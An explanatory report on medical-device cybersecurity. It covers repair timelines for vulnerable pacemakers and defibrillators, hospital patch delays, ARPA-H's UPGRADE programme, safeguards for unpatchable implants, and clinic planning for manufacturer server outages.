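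Medtronic says that after 2020 its repaired defibrillators received the new software automatically when staff read the device at the next clinic visit. That should have raised uptake well above Abbott's, although Medtronic has not published a figure. Automatic installation also means that patients no longer choose whether to accept a small surgical risk. This is easier to justify once tens of thousands of earlier updates have shown that failures are rare, but clinics should still be able to postpone the update for someone who depends on constant pacing.

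### Whether repair can keep up with discovery

Forescout's researchers needed 90 hours with AI tools to find 99 flaws in networking software. Repairs to heart devices and their equipment have taken months or years, counted from the public disclosure:

| Repair | Disclosed | Repair available | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Jude home transmitter | August 2016 | January 2017 | Over 4 months |
| St. Jude pacemakers | August 2016 | August 2017 | 12 months |
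| Medtronic defibrillators, first updates | March 2019 | January 2020 | 10 months |
| Medtronic defibrillators, last updates | March 2019 | June 2021 | 26 months |
| Medtronic home monitors, last updates | July 2025 | May 2026 | 10 months |

Every company except St. Jude, which learned of its flaws from an investor's report, knew about the flaws before the public did, so their actual repair times were longer than the public dates show. In the 2019 case, 12 of the 21 affected product lines eventually received an update. The repair dates show when a repair became available, not when patients received it.

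For hospital equipment in general, the most quoted figure is an average of 491 days to apply a critical security update. It appears in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience* (Hodson, 2026), a cardiology trade magazine article that cites *Operation Patchlight*, from the think tank IFP, in a footnote. The article does not give the original measurement, the hospitals covered, or whether the count began when the flaw became public or when the patch came out. The figure is plausible, since Healthcare Facilities Today's *ARPA-H Announces Program to Automate Cybersecurity in Healthcare* also reports that supported devices can stay vulnerable for more than a year and unsupported ones far longer. But it is not a measurement of implants, and its documentation is too thin for it to serve as a precise baseline.

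Much of the delay in hospitals seems to come after a patch is available. HIT Consultant reports that suppliers patch most critical flaws in products other than medical devices within about 14 days. It also reports that about 8% of more than 1.5 million devices connected to patients (about 120,000) have flaws that attackers are known to have exploited somewhere. Hodson attributes the delay to understaffed security teams and clinical staff who fear that an update will disrupt care.

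Long repair times matter more when other people can find the same flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody else has a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw that a researcher has reported privately. The chance that nobody else has found it is 90% after two months and 60% after ten. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, those figures fall to 64% and 11%. Agreeing to keep a flaw quiet for ten months was reasonable when few people could have found it, but it is much riskier now, especially for flaws in widely available software.

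ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme is meant to shorten the hospital part of the delay. Its software is supposed to find weaknesses, obtain or write patches, test them in a simulated hospital and install them with as little interruption as possible. One of its projects, SHIELD, has a first-phase budget of $6.9 million. According to Hodson, Siemens Healthineers and its partners will simulate patients, staff and equipment to decide which systems to patch first and when, and will suggest alternative staffing and rooms while a machine is out of use.

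Scheduling is a sensible target if fear of disruption causes much of the delay. However, the project concentrates on areas such as imaging and laboratories, and it has not yet reported shorter repair times. Its methods could help clinics keep implant programmers up to date, but they would do less for the implants themselves, because those updates wait for regulatory review and the patient's next visit.

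### Protecting devices that cannot be patched

Some devices will never be fixed. Industrial Cyber's *FDA-MITRE white paper prescribes next steps in managing legacy medical device cybersecurity* explains why hospitals keep them. Equipment is expensive, hospitals buy it on fixed schedules, and a poor rural hospital may have to choose between an insecure machine and no service. The white paper recommends that manufacturers and hospitals agree on how long a device will last and who is responsible for what as it ages, and that small hospitals get help from neighbouring ones.

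Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven gives the advice in the title of Zorz's *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (2026). For equipment in a building, this starts with the network. Health-ISAC's *Active Exploitations of an 11 Year Old Critical Telnetd Vulnerability* (2026) advises hospitals to put older infusion pumps and patient monitors on strictly isolated parts of the network. Monitoring can also be effective because medical devices behave predictably, so an infusion pump that contacts an unfamiliar server is easier to spot than a laptop that does.

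Patients can't be kept on an isolated network, so the safeguards for an old implant have to be in the programmer, the home monitor, the servers and the clinic's practices. The clinic can lock up its programmers and keep them off the general hospital network. The manufacturer can replace old home monitors without surgery and set its servers to reject data or connections that don't fit the device's usual pattern. Preuveneers would also stop treating a patient's phone as a trusted device, because it runs dozens of other companies' apps. A compromised phone can do less damage if its app can only relay readings and can't alter them unnoticed.

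These measures do not repair the radio link, and someone standing next to the patient would bypass most of them. They protect against remote attackers, whom AI helps most, during the years until the current implant's battery runs down and the patient can have a better-protected implant at no extra surgical risk. A clinic that keeps a list of unpatched implants can bring some of those replacements forward by a few months.

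### Planning for an outage at the manufacturer

A clinic may lose access to a manufacturer's servers because of an attack, as clinics partly did with Boston Scientific in August 2026, or because the manufacturer shuts them down to contain a newly found flaw. The same plan can cover both cases. FDA lists a MITRE playbook on regional preparation for medical device incidents, but a heart-device clinic also needs to know which of its patients depend most on the servers.

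Some patients are followed only through remote monitoring. *Outcomes associated with remote monitoring without in-person evaluations*, a 2025 study of 40,367 remotely monitored American veterans, found that 2,154 (5.3%) had no in-person device checks. Their devices had recorded somewhat fewer rhythm problems and treatments than other patients' devices, which suggests that a short gap in monitoring would be less dangerous for them on average. Remote-only follow-up is more common for patients with loop recorders. In an international survey, *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, 37% of respondents said they followed these patients only remotely.

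The number of patients to contact is manageable if the clinic has prepared. In the same survey, clinics that knew the 2023 international guidance on remote monitoring had on average 1,742 pacemaker and 875 defibrillator patients. Boston Scientific made about 22% of the devices in the veterans' study. An outage at a company with that share would affect roughly 570 of such a clinic's patients, of whom about 30 would have no in-person checks. Staff can ring 30 people in a day, but without a list of patients by manufacturer and type of follow-up, they would have to work out whom to ring from records that may be on the failed portal.

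The clinic should therefore keep its own copy of that list, with phone numbers, current settings and a note of who depends on constant pacing or received an implant in the past three months. It also needs a working programmer for each manufacturer's implants that can read them without the company's network, and enough spare appointments for the patients at highest risk. Staff should test the plan once by working for a morning without one manufacturer's portal. When the service returns, somebody has to read the backlog of transmissions, including any alerts that arrived during the outage.
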